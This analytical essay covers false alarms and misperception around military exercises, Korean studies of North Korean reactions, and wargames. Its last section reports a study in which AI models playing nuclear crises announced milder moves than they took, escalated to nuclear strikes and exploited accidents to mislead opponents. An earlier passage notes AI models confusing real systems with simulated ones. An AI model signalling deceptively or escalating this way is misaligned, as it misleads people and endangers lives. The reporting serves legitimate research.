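The Americans had given notice of the flight the day before. Bahk (2026), in *Military seeks closer coordination with US forces after drone misidentification*, reports the findings of South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff. An officer at the army corps responsible for the area received a text message that mentioned only an altitude already approved for live firing. The drone's higher planned altitude was in an attached photo of an official document. No American flight had gone above the approved altitude before, and the officer seems to have assumed that this was another routine flight within the corps' own authority. The officer did not tell headquarters or the units on the border.

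Following the rules would probably have prevented the mistake. They required written approval from the army's operations command for low flights and from the air force's for higher ones. But both militaries had got into the habit of arranging flights by text message, and this time the Americans had not obtained the air force's approval. The inquiry found fault with both sides, although an early Korea Times editorial had said that the US side followed established procedures and had blamed the South Korean chain of command. The defence ministry removed the corps commander pending further review, but a military source told Bahk that punishing individuals would not be enough to prevent a repeat.

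In a second case within days, on 3 August, a civilian drone with permission to fly below 500 feet climbed higher, and the troops who saw it had to work out whether it was the one their corps had approved. The notice had arrived, but it no longer matched the drone's flight. A notice that describes a flight too precisely can fail when the plan changes, while a vague one may also fit an intruder.

When allies give each other poor notice of exercises, they can also be less able to explain them to a rival. In February 2026 China sent up fighters when a large formation of American F-16s from South Korea approached its air defence zone. South Korea's military complained that the Americans had not shared detailed training plans. If Beijing had asked Seoul what the aircraft were doing, Seoul might not have been able to say.

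### Keeping the label attached

Drills are easy to mistake for real emergencies partly because organisers want them to be realistic. Staff who practise with real message formats and equipment are better prepared for an emergency, but if the label marking the drill as an exercise is lost, little else will distinguish it from a real one.

Even routine tests can be mistaken for attacks. NORAD used to check its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD then switched these checks to a format with no space for a number of missiles. A similar fault could still garble a test message, but could no longer make it look like an attack warning.

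Format changes of this kind keep the label and the content together. Separate test computers go further by keeping simulated content off live systems. Both measures have limits, because exercises with real aircraft have to use real airspace. South Korea's troops will therefore always depend on someone passing on the flight plan.

The remaining defence is to check a warning against evidence from another source, but this can also make people too relaxed. In 1979 American duty officers held 78 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America, and none of the detections turned out to be an attack. Hart and Goldwater doubted whether command-post staff could have handled a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of false data.

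### AI-written exercise material

Armed forces have begun to use AI to write and analyse exercises. *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, published in Eurasia Review in October 2026, reports that multinational staff used an AI-enabled system to develop material at a NATO scripting event in September, and that the US Army's III Armored Corps tested AI planning tools with British and Polish partners. The article argues that such tools could remove the exercise label from fictional events.

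In one imagined case, a command-post exercise includes a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. Along the way, the label marking the strike as fictional disappears. An officer then sees three documents that agree and may take them for three confirmations, though all come from one invented event. This is the same mistake as counting blood stocks and field hospitals as independent evidence when one order produced both. Asking a human to approve the response would not help much if that person could not find out that the strike was fictional.

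The article explicitly calls this chain of events hypothetical. It reports no case in which AI caused an exercise to spill over into real operations, and it doesn't estimate how often AI summaries drop exercise labels. The mechanism is plausible because people already lose labels in the same way. The Korean text message was in effect a summary of the document attached to it, and left out the one detail that mattered. AI tools could produce many more summaries and pass them on faster than anyone could check them. But software could also copy a label into every document derived from an exercise more reliably than a tired officer would. Which effect is larger will depend on how armed forces build these systems.

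A second risk is that an AI agent used for training might have access to live messaging or equipment. The article argues that an instruction such as "exercise only" is not enough, and that the receiving systems should reject the agent's orders. This seems right, especially since some AI models in 2026 tests mistook real systems for simulated ones. NORAD drew the same lesson when it moved its testing elsewhere.

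The article's most useful proposal is to test these safeguards by deliberately breaking them. Exercise staff would remove a label, replay an old briefing or send a simulated order towards a protected live system, then record what got through and how long it took to regain control. The results would give armed forces a measure of how often the label is lost, which the argument currently lacks.

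## Statistical studies of how adversaries react to exercises

Unlike case histories, statistical studies include exercises that provoke little reaction. Some compare periods with and without exercises, while others follow many pairs of states for decades. Most of this work concerns Korea, where the United States and South Korea have held regular joint exercises since 1976 and North Korea routinely objects. Findings differ on whether these exercises make North Korea more hostile. Statistical studies measure what governments say and do, which is only indirect evidence of what those governments believe.

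### Three studies of North Korea

D'Orazio (2012), in *War Games*, counted North Korea's hostile words (such as threats and protests) and hostile deeds (from shows of force to armed attacks) towards each of the two allies in every week from 1998 to 2010. The counts came from 6.5 million news reports, from which software extracted the date, actor, action and target of each event. He compared the weeks of the main joint exercises, and the two weeks on either side, with all other weeks, allowing for a long-term trend.

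The table converts his coefficients into percentage differences from ordinary weeks. Asterisks mark the two results that he counts as statistically significant.

| North Korean behaviour | Two weeks before | During | Two weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile deeds towards the United States | +27% | +59%* | +47% |
| Hostile words towards the United States | −1% | +22% | −13% |
| Hostile deeds towards South Korea | +71%* | +26% | −10% |
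| Hostile words towards South Korea | +6% | −1% | −5% |

D'Orazio concluded that North Korea does not systematically escalate around exercises. He thought this was because it responds with hostility to so many things that exercise weeks hardly stand out, and because advance notice gives it time to prepare a routine response.

His estimates are more precise for hostile words than for hostile deeds. The standard errors make it unlikely that hostile words towards South Korea rose by more than about 27% during exercises. But hostile deeds towards the United States in the two weeks afterwards could have done anything from falling slightly to more than doubling.

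D'Orazio used a lenient threshold, under which about one comparison in ten looks significant by chance, so the two significant results could be partly luck. But both come from the more intense exercises, a group that includes field exercises and drills held in response to North Korean acts. Hostile deeds towards the United States were about twice as common during these exercises as in ordinary weeks, and hostile deeds towards South Korea were about twice as common in the two weeks before them. Exercises run mostly on computers had no significant effect. D'Orazio considered the evidence about intensity inconclusive.

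*DPRK provocations and US-ROK Military Exercises* (Cha, Lee and Lim, 2016), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covers the spring and late-summer US-South Korean exercises from 2005 to 2016. For each exercise, the researchers listed friendly and hostile exchanges, judged whether relations were good or bad beforehand, and checked whether relations changed over the following two to three months. They found a "null effect": good relations stayed good, and bad relations stayed bad. In 2008, for instance, American and North Korean negotiators met in Geneva within a week of the spring exercise. CSIS's summary of the study, *U.S.-ROK Exercises Do Not Provoke North Korea*, adds that relations four to eight weeks before an exercise predict North Korean provocations better than the exercise itself does.

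This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The United States and South Korea held both exercises every year, so the study has no spring or summer without an exercise for comparison. It shows that the exercises did not turn good relations into bad ones, but not how North Korea would have behaved without the exercises. The lists also include American acts, such as President Bush calling Kim Jong-il a "tyrant" in 2005, so they describe the relationship as a whole more than North Korea's reaction.

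Bernhardt and Sukin's *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion, that joint exercises fail to deter North Korea and lead to more hostile rhetoric and actions. Bernhardt's dissertation, *The causes and consequences of joint military exercises* (2020), which includes a version of the paper, reports that North Korea responds more intensely to more threatening exercises. This suggests that its protests are more than a ritual.

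### Why the Korean studies disagree

The studies count different things as a reaction. The "null effect" is on the state of relations, which can stay the same while North Korea fires more missiles. CSIS's *How Provocative Are U.S.-ROK Exercises?*, which reported the spring results, also found that small provocations during and after exercises became more common after 2009, when the exercises grew longer.

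Even this does not show that the exercises caused the provocations, because a longer exercise is more likely to overlap with a provocation by chance. By CSIS's count, North Korea carried out 1.7 major provocations a year from 1994 to 2008 and 9 a year from 2009 to 2016. The spring exercise of 2008 lasted six days, and a later one lasted 54. At those rates, if North Korea had chosen its dates without regard to exercises, the six-day exercise would have contained 0.03 major provocations on average and the 54-day exercise 1.3. A fair test would compare the daily rate of provocations during exercises with the rate at other times. CSIS also notes that the jump in provocations began soon after the outside world learned of Kim Jong-il's stroke, so a change inside North Korea may explain the jump.

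The time window a study uses also matters. CSIS's *Exactly How Provocative are U.S.-ROK Military Exercises?*, an earlier commentary arguing that North Korea did tend to answer exercises with force, describes two missile launches a few hours before a spring exercise began. A study that counted only events during exercises would miss those launches and many later ones, because according to NK News' *Patterns of behavior*, North Korea usually waits until an exercise is over to test missiles, unless major American forces take part.

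North Korea's habits may also have changed. When it fired ballistic missiles during the spring exercise in March 2026, Yang reported in *North Korea Launches Ballistic Missiles... Unusual Move During South Korea-US Drills* that South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff said such launches during exercises had been rare since 2020. But North Korea launched missiles five times during the two main exercises of 2023.

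A wider window captures delayed reactions, but also more unrelated events. North Korea sank the South Korean warship Cheonan on 26 March 2010, eight days after that spring's exercise ended, according to the dates given by Cha and colleagues. In both their study and D'Orazio's, the sinking would fall in the period after an exercise, whatever North Korea's reason for it.

The studies are closer on the size of exercises than their conclusions suggest. D'Orazio's only significant results come from intense exercises, which is the pattern to expect if Bernhardt and Sukin's argument is right. Averaging over all exercises partly hides this pattern because the average includes computer-based exercises that put few extra troops in the field.

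Finally, the studies need a baseline, an estimate of how North Korea would have behaved without the exercise. D'Orazio used weeks that were not close to a major exercise, but some of them may have included smaller drills that his list left out. CSIS used relations in the preceding weeks and months, when North Korea already knew that an exercise was coming. If the prospect of the exercise had already worsened relations, the CSIS baseline would include part of the exercise's effect.

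The largest field exercise has usually taken place in spring, so anything else that makes North Korea more active in spring can look like a reaction to it. South Korean elections may be one such cause. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, lists four missile tests before the parliamentary election of April 2020, nine weapons tests before the presidential election of March 2022 and another missile test eight days before the election of April 2024. Because elections and exercises fall so close together, researchers need many years of data to separate their effects.

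### Why alliances may matter

Outside Korea, the broadest study is *Deterrence and Restraint*, which covers joint exercises around the world from 1973 to 2003. It analyzes directed pairs of states, so North Korea acting against South Korea is a separate case from the reverse. Because states often exercise where they already expect trouble, the study first models what leads one state to start a conflict with another, then estimates how exercises affect the chance that the conflict escalates. Joint exercises in general did not raise that chance, and exercises between formal allies lowered it for both the participating states and their adversaries.

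The explanation is that an exercise can embolden a weaker partner, while an alliance restrains that partner by settling in advance what the stronger one will and will not support. Georgia had no such alliance when it joined Sea Breeze 2008, an exercise with 16 countries, five of them NATO members. Partly because of the exercise and partly for other reasons, Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, came to believe that he had Western backing for a tougher line on the breakaway regions that Russia supported. A month after the exercise, Georgian forces moved against the capital of South Ossetia, and Russia went to war with Georgia.

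This mechanism differs from a false alarm because the person who drew the wrong conclusion took part in the exercise. The Georgian war also falls outside the years the study covers, so it illustrates the theory but does not test it. States may also form alliances mainly with cautious partners, in which case the choice of partner explains some of the calm.

The United States and South Korea are allies, so the study implies that their exercises should make escalation less likely. Bernhardt and Sukin's finding is consistent with this, because an exercise could help prevent a war and still prompt threats and missile launches.

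Exercises between states without a formal defence alliance have become more common since the Cold War, according to Bernhardt's dissertation, which uses a new data set of more than 5,000 joint exercises. But many of these exercises rehearse peacekeeping or disaster relief, which is unlikely to embolden anyone. Modern War Institute's *How to Train Your Dragon* extends the data to American and Chinese exercises from 2017 to 2024. Researchers could use the extended data to study how China's neighbours respond to its exercises, but they would have to collect data on the responses themselves.

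### Suspended exercises

The United States and South Korea have sometimes called off exercises, which in principle gives researchers the missing comparison. In January 1992 they suspended Team Spirit, a field exercise that at its peak was almost four times the size of REFORGER. According to the US Institute of Peace's *After North Korea Summit, Military Cooperation Can Reduce Tensions*, the suspension led directly to North Korea signing a nuclear safeguards agreement. After meeting Kim Jong Un in June 2018, President Trump announced that he would stop the "war games". The allies then suspended or shrank their large exercises but kept up other training, as Roehrig describes in *ROK-U.S. Exercises and Denuclearizing North Korea*.

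Neither case isolates the effect of the exercises, because the allies cancelled them as part of diplomacy that might have calmed North Korea anyway. In 2018 the two Koreas also signed a military agreement. An exercise cancelled for reasons unrelated to Korea would be a better test. The allies cancelled at least one such exercise, the field exercise Foal Eagle in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. But the attacks may themselves have changed how North Korea behaved that autumn, and a single cancellation is weak evidence.

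Trump's further cut to drills with South Korea may offer another test. Defense Priorities, a group that favours a smaller American military role abroad, has defended the cut, arguing that the United States had used up much of its military capacity in the Middle East. If lack of capacity was the real reason, the timing of the cut did not depend on North Korea's conduct, so any later change in that conduct would be easier to interpret than in 1992 or 2018. North Korea could still read the cut as a sign of weaker American support for Seoul, which might make it bolder even if it felt safer.

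### Evidence from Taiwan

Statistical work on Taiwan has mainly examined how China reacts to American arms sales, and has some of the same problems. The Diplomat (2022) compared 11 arms sales under Presidents Trump and Biden with Chinese military flights into Taiwan's air defence zone. It found no correlation before July 2022, when China seemed to respond to a sale with flights for the first time.

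Liang's *A Study on the Correlation Between U.S. Arms Sales to Taiwan* covers 2020 to 2023 and describes arms sales as a necessary condition for conflict, which it measures by Chinese flights near the island. The two results can both be true. A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and when sales are frequent, almost any burst of flights will follow a recent sale, and so will almost any calm month. Liang warns that the results explain only part of what happened in those years, because data on the flights are limited.

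Chinese activity near Taiwan can also rise without an obvious trigger. Air University's *Less Politics, More Military* (2025) describes aggressive incursions in January 2025, although there had been no major political incident and China had just announced that it would let some of its residents travel to Taiwan again. If Taiwan or the United States had held an exercise that month, observers might well have called the incursions a response to it.

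### Provocation and misperception

Even if Bernhardt and Sukin are right that exercises provoke North Korea, its leaders may not mistake them for preparations to invade. An exercise can provoke a hostile reaction from a rival that has no false beliefs about it. For example, a government that knows an exercise is harmless may fire a missile in the hope of getting the next one cancelled. Counts based on news reports can also miss misperception, because a frightened government may ready its forces and say nothing in public. Such a count for November 1983 would have missed the Soviet alert in East Germany.

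North Korea's stronger reaction to more threatening exercises suggests fear, but a government that was only bargaining would also complain most about the exercises it most wanted to stop. Kim Il Sung's hands reportedly shook with anger when he discussed Team Spirit with an American congressman in 1993. He may have been afraid, but he was also talking to someone who could carry the message back to Washington.

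North Korea's treatment of the United States and South Korea gives clearer evidence of bargaining. Cha and colleagues found that in 2008 it kept talking to Washington while it was hostile to Seoul, and CSIS found the reverse in 2005 and 2006. A government that thought the two allies were about to invade together would have less reason to treat them so differently, although it might hope to divide them. Domestic politics may also matter, since provocations became more frequent after Kim Jong-il's stroke and more intense during exercises under his son.

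North Korea's motive for opposing the exercises matters far more for preventing a false alarm than for deciding whether to offer a pause as a concession. Better information may reassure North Korea if it is afraid, but gives it no reason to change its behaviour if it is bargaining. The offer of a pause has value as long as North Korea wants the exercises to stop, whatever the reason.

Researchers could try to separate the motives by looking for behaviour that one of them predicts and the others do not.

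| Motive | Military measures hidden from outsiders | If the rival learns more about the exercise | When hostility should peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Many, such as dispersing aircraft or moving leaders to shelters | Hostility falls | When forces able to attack are closest |
| Bargaining | Few | Little change | When a concession seems within reach |
| Domestic politics | Few | Little change | When leaders most need support at home |

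Some of these data exist in satellite images and intercepts, which can reveal military measures that never reach the news, but governments keep most of these images and intercepts secret. D'Orazio's category of hostile deeds combines shows of force with armed attacks, and separating the two would be an easy first step. Governments could also vary how much they tell a rival about otherwise similar exercises and record the response. Korea has only two large exercises a year, so getting a clear answer there would take a long time.

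Even evidence of fear would not prove misperception, since a government may take precautions against an attack that it rightly thinks unlikely. To find out how often observers are wrong, researchers would need to compare the estimates observers made before each exercise ended with what the organiser intended. The East German and Czechoslovak reports on Able Archer 83 are the right kind of source. Similar reports on each year's Able Archer would show how often Warsaw Pact analysts suspected an attack, including in years that historians have had no reason to study.

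## What players learn about an adversary from games

Historians can seldom compare what one government expected of another with what the other intended. A wargame allows this comparison in an afternoon, because each team can write down its expectations before the other team moves. How much players learn about a real rival depends on who plays the rival. This is usually a compatriot, sometimes a citizen of the rival state, and recently also an AI model.

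### Americans playing Soviets

In September 1961, less than a month after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, American officials spent a long weekend playing out a crisis over the city. The Hoover Institution's archive record, *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961*, lists two teams of about four players each from the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department. They made four moves, and umpires judged the results.

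Schelling took part in several games of this kind. He told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that he had expected it to be easy to write scenarios that would escalate to the brink of nuclear war. One early game was meant to study decisions at Strategic Air Command's headquarters, because its designers thought the fighting would quickly turn nuclear, but after many games little had happened there. The umpires fed the teams false information about each other to make them more aggressive, but this rarely worked.

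Schelling thought players were reluctant to escalate for two reasons. Senior American officials were cautious people who could not bring themselves to be reckless even in play, and they assumed that Soviet leaders were much the same. The second reason makes the games poor evidence about Moscow. A Soviet team of careful Americans avoids firing on American troops and sends East Germans instead. The American team then meets a careful opponent and feels it has learned something about the Soviet Union, although no Soviet citizen was involved. Schelling hoped the games showed that real escalation is hard to start, but he was sure only that they showed how American officials behaved.

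The course of a game can depend on which Americans play it. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes the "Cold War Games" that two divisions of the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. An observer who saw only one division's games would have formed a firm and possibly wrong idea of how a nuclear crisis unfolds.

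In June 1983, five months before Able Archer, the Pentagon began a much larger game called Proud Prophet. According to War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, several hundred people took part. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the top American decisions through stand-ins, and Schelling directed the umpires. The American team followed NATO doctrine. The Soviet team, made up of Defense Department staff, intelligence analysts and others, followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them.

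When Warsaw Pact forces began to break through in Germany during the game, Weinberger ordered a limited strike with small nuclear artillery shells. American planners had assumed that Moscow would respond by accepting a ceasefire. Instead, the Soviet team fired back, and both sides moved on to larger weapons. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other, much as India and Pakistan would distrust their own hotline three years later. The game ended in general nuclear war, with half a billion dead.

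The game usefully showed that the people who wrote NATO's plans and the people who studied the Soviet Union expected different things. War Room infers that the American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, but the game cannot show this because the Soviet players were American too. Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, says that it led Weinberger and Vessey to discard launch on warning and the early use of nuclear weapons. But if the specialists on the Soviet team had been wrong about Moscow, the other players would have adopted their mistake.

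According to the same article, the Pentagon's report on Proud Prophet observed that signals that seem simple and clear to the sender are hard for the other side to understand, even in a game. This finding is more robust because it does not depend on how well players imitated Soviet generals. If Americans misread signals from other Americans who share their language and training, they will probably find a foreign government's signals even harder to read.

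Games of this kind are also good at exposing problems on one's own side, even without the adversary present. In another game that Schelling described, American, British, French and German players tested a new procedure that divided a crisis into stages and settled in advance what the allies would do in each. After two and a half days, the players agreed that the procedure had merely shifted their arguments from what to do next to which stage they were in.

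### A crisis game with no opponent

A game played once cannot separate the effect of the scenario from the effect of the players. So Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams. The players ranged from students to senior officials, officers and executives, and the sites included the US Naval War College, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American.

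Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country, "Our State", in a dispute over territory with its equal, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirred up a revolt in the territory and claimed it. In the second, Other State invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some teams learned that they could hack the system that carries Other State's launch orders, and some learned that Other State could hack theirs. The table gives the share of teams that put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario and the share that used nuclear weapons in the second.

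| What the team was told | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| We can hack them | 41% | 21% |
| Each can hack the other | 38% | 11% |
| They can hack us | 28% | 0% |
| Neither can hack the other | 28% | 0% |

In these games, the fear of losing control of their missiles mostly made players more careful, although many scholars had predicted that it would tempt a country to strike early. After the first scenario, 60% of players whose team could be hacked but could not hack back said that this weakness had led to nuclear restraint. The teams with an advantage took greater risks. However, the percentages for nuclear use come from few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21% was about six teams and 11% was about three.

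A rival might see only part of what these teams did. In the second scenario, almost 90% of the teams that could hack Other State put their nuclear forces on alert. Other State would have seen the alert without knowing about the hacking tool behind it. Some of the vulnerable teams responded by giving lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or by automating the launch, and Other State might not have noticed these steps until something went wrong. One team, however, planned to tell Other State what it had done.

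The teams never faced an opponent, and no umpire told them the results of their decisions, so the experiment was hardly a wargame by Perla's definition. The design made the teams' answers directly comparable, which a live opponent would have prevented, but it also gave players no chance to discover that they were wrong about Other State. The experiment is evidence about how people behave in a crisis, but not about whether playing improves their judgement of a rival.

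Comparing how teams from different countries play the same game could help correct what Grabo called mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as we do. The Hoover Institution reports that Schneider has since been running games around the world to compare how people from different countries and cultures respond to a crisis. If teams from two rival states responded differently to the same briefing, each would have a rough measure of how wrong it would be to predict the other's response from its own.

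### Imagining the rival's point of view

Officers who play the enemy are supposed to come away sympathizing with its position, or at least understanding it. Jervis's account of the security dilemma gives reason to hope that this understanding would calm a rivalry, because leaders who saw how threatening they looked to the other side would be slower to treat a frightened reaction as aggression.

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran survey experiments with members of the public in China and the United States. They found the kind of thinking that drives the security dilemma in both countries, and more of it among Chinese respondents. Asking people to consider the other side's perspective changed the policies they favoured, but often towards escalation.

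An American who tries to see a US naval patrol from China's perspective may conclude that China is frightened and that the patrols should stop. She may also conclude that China regards the United States as an enemy and is preparing to act on that view, in which case more patrols look prudent. Her conclusion depends on what she already believed about China's thinking. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review for the US Army War College, likewise warns that taking an adversary's perspective can make security-dilemma thinking worse when people already feel threatened.

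A more hawkish answer may be just as accurate. A respondent who realises for the first time that the other side is afraid may correctly raise her estimate of the risk of war. The experiment measured which policies people preferred, so it does not show whether they understood the other country better or worse. But it is evidence against the assumption that people who understand a rival better also feel friendlier towards it.

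The effect also varies from person to person. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, an experiment on Americans' support for international cooperation, found that the exercise had little effect on many respondents but a larger effect on independents and moderate Republicans. A game might therefore change the minds of only some players on a team.

The difference between members of the public and generals may matter less than it seems. Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions.

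Playing in groups does not obviously reduce misperception. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour conflict, and that diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones. *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), by Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues, found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised it less in response to new information. If this holds in wargames, the opening briefing may shape a team's view of the enemy more than the enemy's later actions do.

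Time pressure probably makes players more likely to retaliate. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found that people who decide by intuition lean towards retaliation, while careful thought favours diplomacy. They drew on an experiment, a survey, Cold War documents and a case study of Reagan. Abbe similarly recommends slowing decisions down. Organisers who speed up the clock to make a game exciting may therefore be influencing its outcome.

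Abbe recommends that officials seek information about how the rival sees things and treat their own guesses as assumptions to test. She also suggests recruiting people with bicultural backgrounds, who are used to switching between frames of reference. This seems a sensible way to choose an enemy team. Her review of psychological research suggests that Americans are especially likely to project their own outlook onto others and to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances. East Asians, on average, consider more explanations. Yet Chinese observers view American intentions more negatively than Americans view Chinese ones, so considering more explanations evidently does not guarantee that people will judge a rival charitably.

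Abbe's oldest example of what can be learned by looking for information comes from the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian. In 1961, he reported that on an earlier visit to the Soviet Union he had found the distorted Soviet picture of Americans "curiously similar" to the American picture of Soviet people, with each side seeing the other as the aggressor. The officials who played the Soviet team in the Berlin game that September could not have supplied that information, however hard they tried to think like Russians.

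### Games with the rival in the room

A few games include players from the rival state. The RUKUS games, named after Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, grew out of unofficial naval talks in the last years of the Cold War. Officers from the three navies worked through fictional crises at sea, usually as partners. Games like these can teach officers how another navy gives orders, reports incidents and uses its terms, but they teach less about how it would behave as an enemy. France joined in 2003, and the series stopped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, despite any goodwill it had built among naval officers.

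In some simulations of an India–Pakistan crisis, Indians and Pakistanis have played against each other. The US Naval Postgraduate School ran one in 2013 with retired officers and other experts from both countries, and limited fighting quickly grew into full-scale war. A Pakistani general who misjudges an Indian move in such a game can ask the Indian who made it what he meant, which neither army managed to do during Brasstacks. Retired officers can also speak more freely than serving ones, but their knowledge may be years out of date, and their successors may act differently.

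Track II dialogues between the United States and China, which are unofficial talks between experts and former officials, have used scenario games. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, published in May 2024, describes one about military AI. In the scenario, one country's AI-controlled weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. The first country then has to convince the second that it never meant to attack and that the algorithm was at fault. The organisers called the countries "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land" so that nobody had to defend China or the United States.

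The players quickly concluded that in a relationship as tense as the American–Chinese one, nobody would believe a claim that an incident was an accident. A country could hope to prove it only if it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. A former senior US official who took part called the game "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". The official said the Chinese participants had wanted to discuss broad principles but saw that they would have to go into detail. The group then worked on guidelines for testing military AI, including how to investigate an accident when neither country would let the other's investigators in.

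Invented countries free players from repeating official positions, which probably made it easier to admit that the excuse would fail. But players acting for Green-Land reveal less about what Beijing or Washington would do. The game also lacks the history that makes each government distrust the other, unless the players bring that history with them.

Some of what the participants learned did not come from games. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that the American and Chinese sides had misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until they put their definitions in writing. The Chinese might say "platform" where the Americans said "system". Such a misunderstanding could spoil a game unnoticed, because both teams would think they had agreed on the rules.

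Direct contact can also create new uncertainty about an adversary's attitude. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75%. When the Americans objected, he asked whether the result would be one dead American. The former US official thought he might have been joking, but the Americans in the room did not know what his attitude was.

The accounts of this game come from Americans, who could be mistaken about what the Chinese learned. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) offers partial support from the Chinese side. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, takes part in a separate Track II dialogue on AI between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. She writes that a false warning or an unintended cyber action by an AI system could easily look like a deliberate attack,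 and proposes emergency contact points between the two governments. This is also the lesson of the Green-Land game, but she does not say that she or anyone else learned it from a game.

Players may also behave differently because they are being watched. The former official assumed that every meeting included someone collecting intelligence for Beijing, and welcomed this as the fastest way to get a message to the Chinese government. But a player who expects his moves to be reported to the other government has a reason to seem tougher, or more reasonable, than his own government would be. In Jervis's terms, moves in a joint game are signals rather than indices. The questions a player asks, or the things that surprise him, may be better evidence because he is less likely to have planned his reactions.

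Participants defend these dialogues mainly on other grounds. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman says that seven years of talks with Tsinghua have rested on mutual interest, not trust, and that their value lies in letting experts explore ideas that governments can disown. His colleague Ryan Hass says progress has been uneven and some meetings seemed to achieve nothing. Hass also calls the official American–Chinese talks on AI in 2024 "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The unofficial dialogue had by then been going for about five years, but too little of whatever its members understood about each other had reached the officials at those talks.

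Organisers rarely measure whether joint games have lasting effects. They tend to ask players for their impressions, often straight after an intense few days together, when most people will say they have learned a lot. A better test would be to ask each player before the game to predict how the rival would act in several situations, ask again a year later, and compare the answers with what people on the other side say they would do. The results would also need to be compared with those of a similar group who read a briefing but did not play. Researchers could also check for changes in attitude indirectly. In *Putting Threat into Perspective*, people summarised speeches that Bill Clinton and Saddam Hussein gave during a 1996 crisis, and the hunger for power they perceived in each speaker served as a measure of threat.

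China and the US may soon have an opportunity to learn how well each can predict the other in its absence, which no joint game has yet shown. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that in May 2026 Xiao called for "joint or parallel scenario exercises" on AI risks. In parallel exercises, each country would play the same scenario at home and give up the chance to question the other side, but each could record what it expected the other to do, and the two could later exchange results.

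### AI models as players

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, kept this kind of record with AI models as the players. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises, 329 turns in all. All three companies have since released newer models, which may play differently.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a signal (what it announced it would do) and an action (what it did), which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number that the models could not see. For example, nuclear signalling (the mildest nuclear step) was 125, using tactical nuclear weapons was 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. He used these numbers to measure how far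 each action departed from the signal and how far off each forecast was.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on 72–75% of turns, and Gemini on about half. Claude's average hides a pattern that an opponent could easily have missed:

| Level of Claude's action | Matched the signal | Milder than the signal | Harsher than the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
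| Middle (200–500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (over 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Claude's announcements matched its actions when little was at stake but understated them once the crisis turned serious. Its opponents had the record of earlier turns but still did not adjust. At one point GPT-5.2 attributed the gap to "poor self-calibration", as though Claude had tried to keep its word and failed. Payne calls this projection, which closely resembles mirror-imaging in people.

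The forecasts were fairly good on average. In games without a deadline, Claude's missed by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Overall, GPT-5.2 expected its opponents to be milder than they were, and Gemini expected them to be harsher. But these averages conceal the most important errors. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one to the other models. In games with a deadline, its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 and it won three-quarters of them, so opponents who had correctly learned that it was cautious badly misjudged it.

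In one such game, GPT-5.2 announced a serious escalation on turn 18 and then took only a mild conventional step. Gemini noted GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on threats and forecast a conventional attack for turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. Repeated exercises make warnings less effective in the same way. The simulation also randomly replaced some chosen actions with more violent ones to represent accidents, and in both games this turned GPT-5.2's move into all-out nuclear war.

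These accidents recreate the Green-Land problem, because only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. The models sometimes treated their own accidents as an opportunity, reasoning that the opponent would now overestimate their willingness to take risks. A human government might make the same calculation, which gives its rival another reason to doubt an apology.

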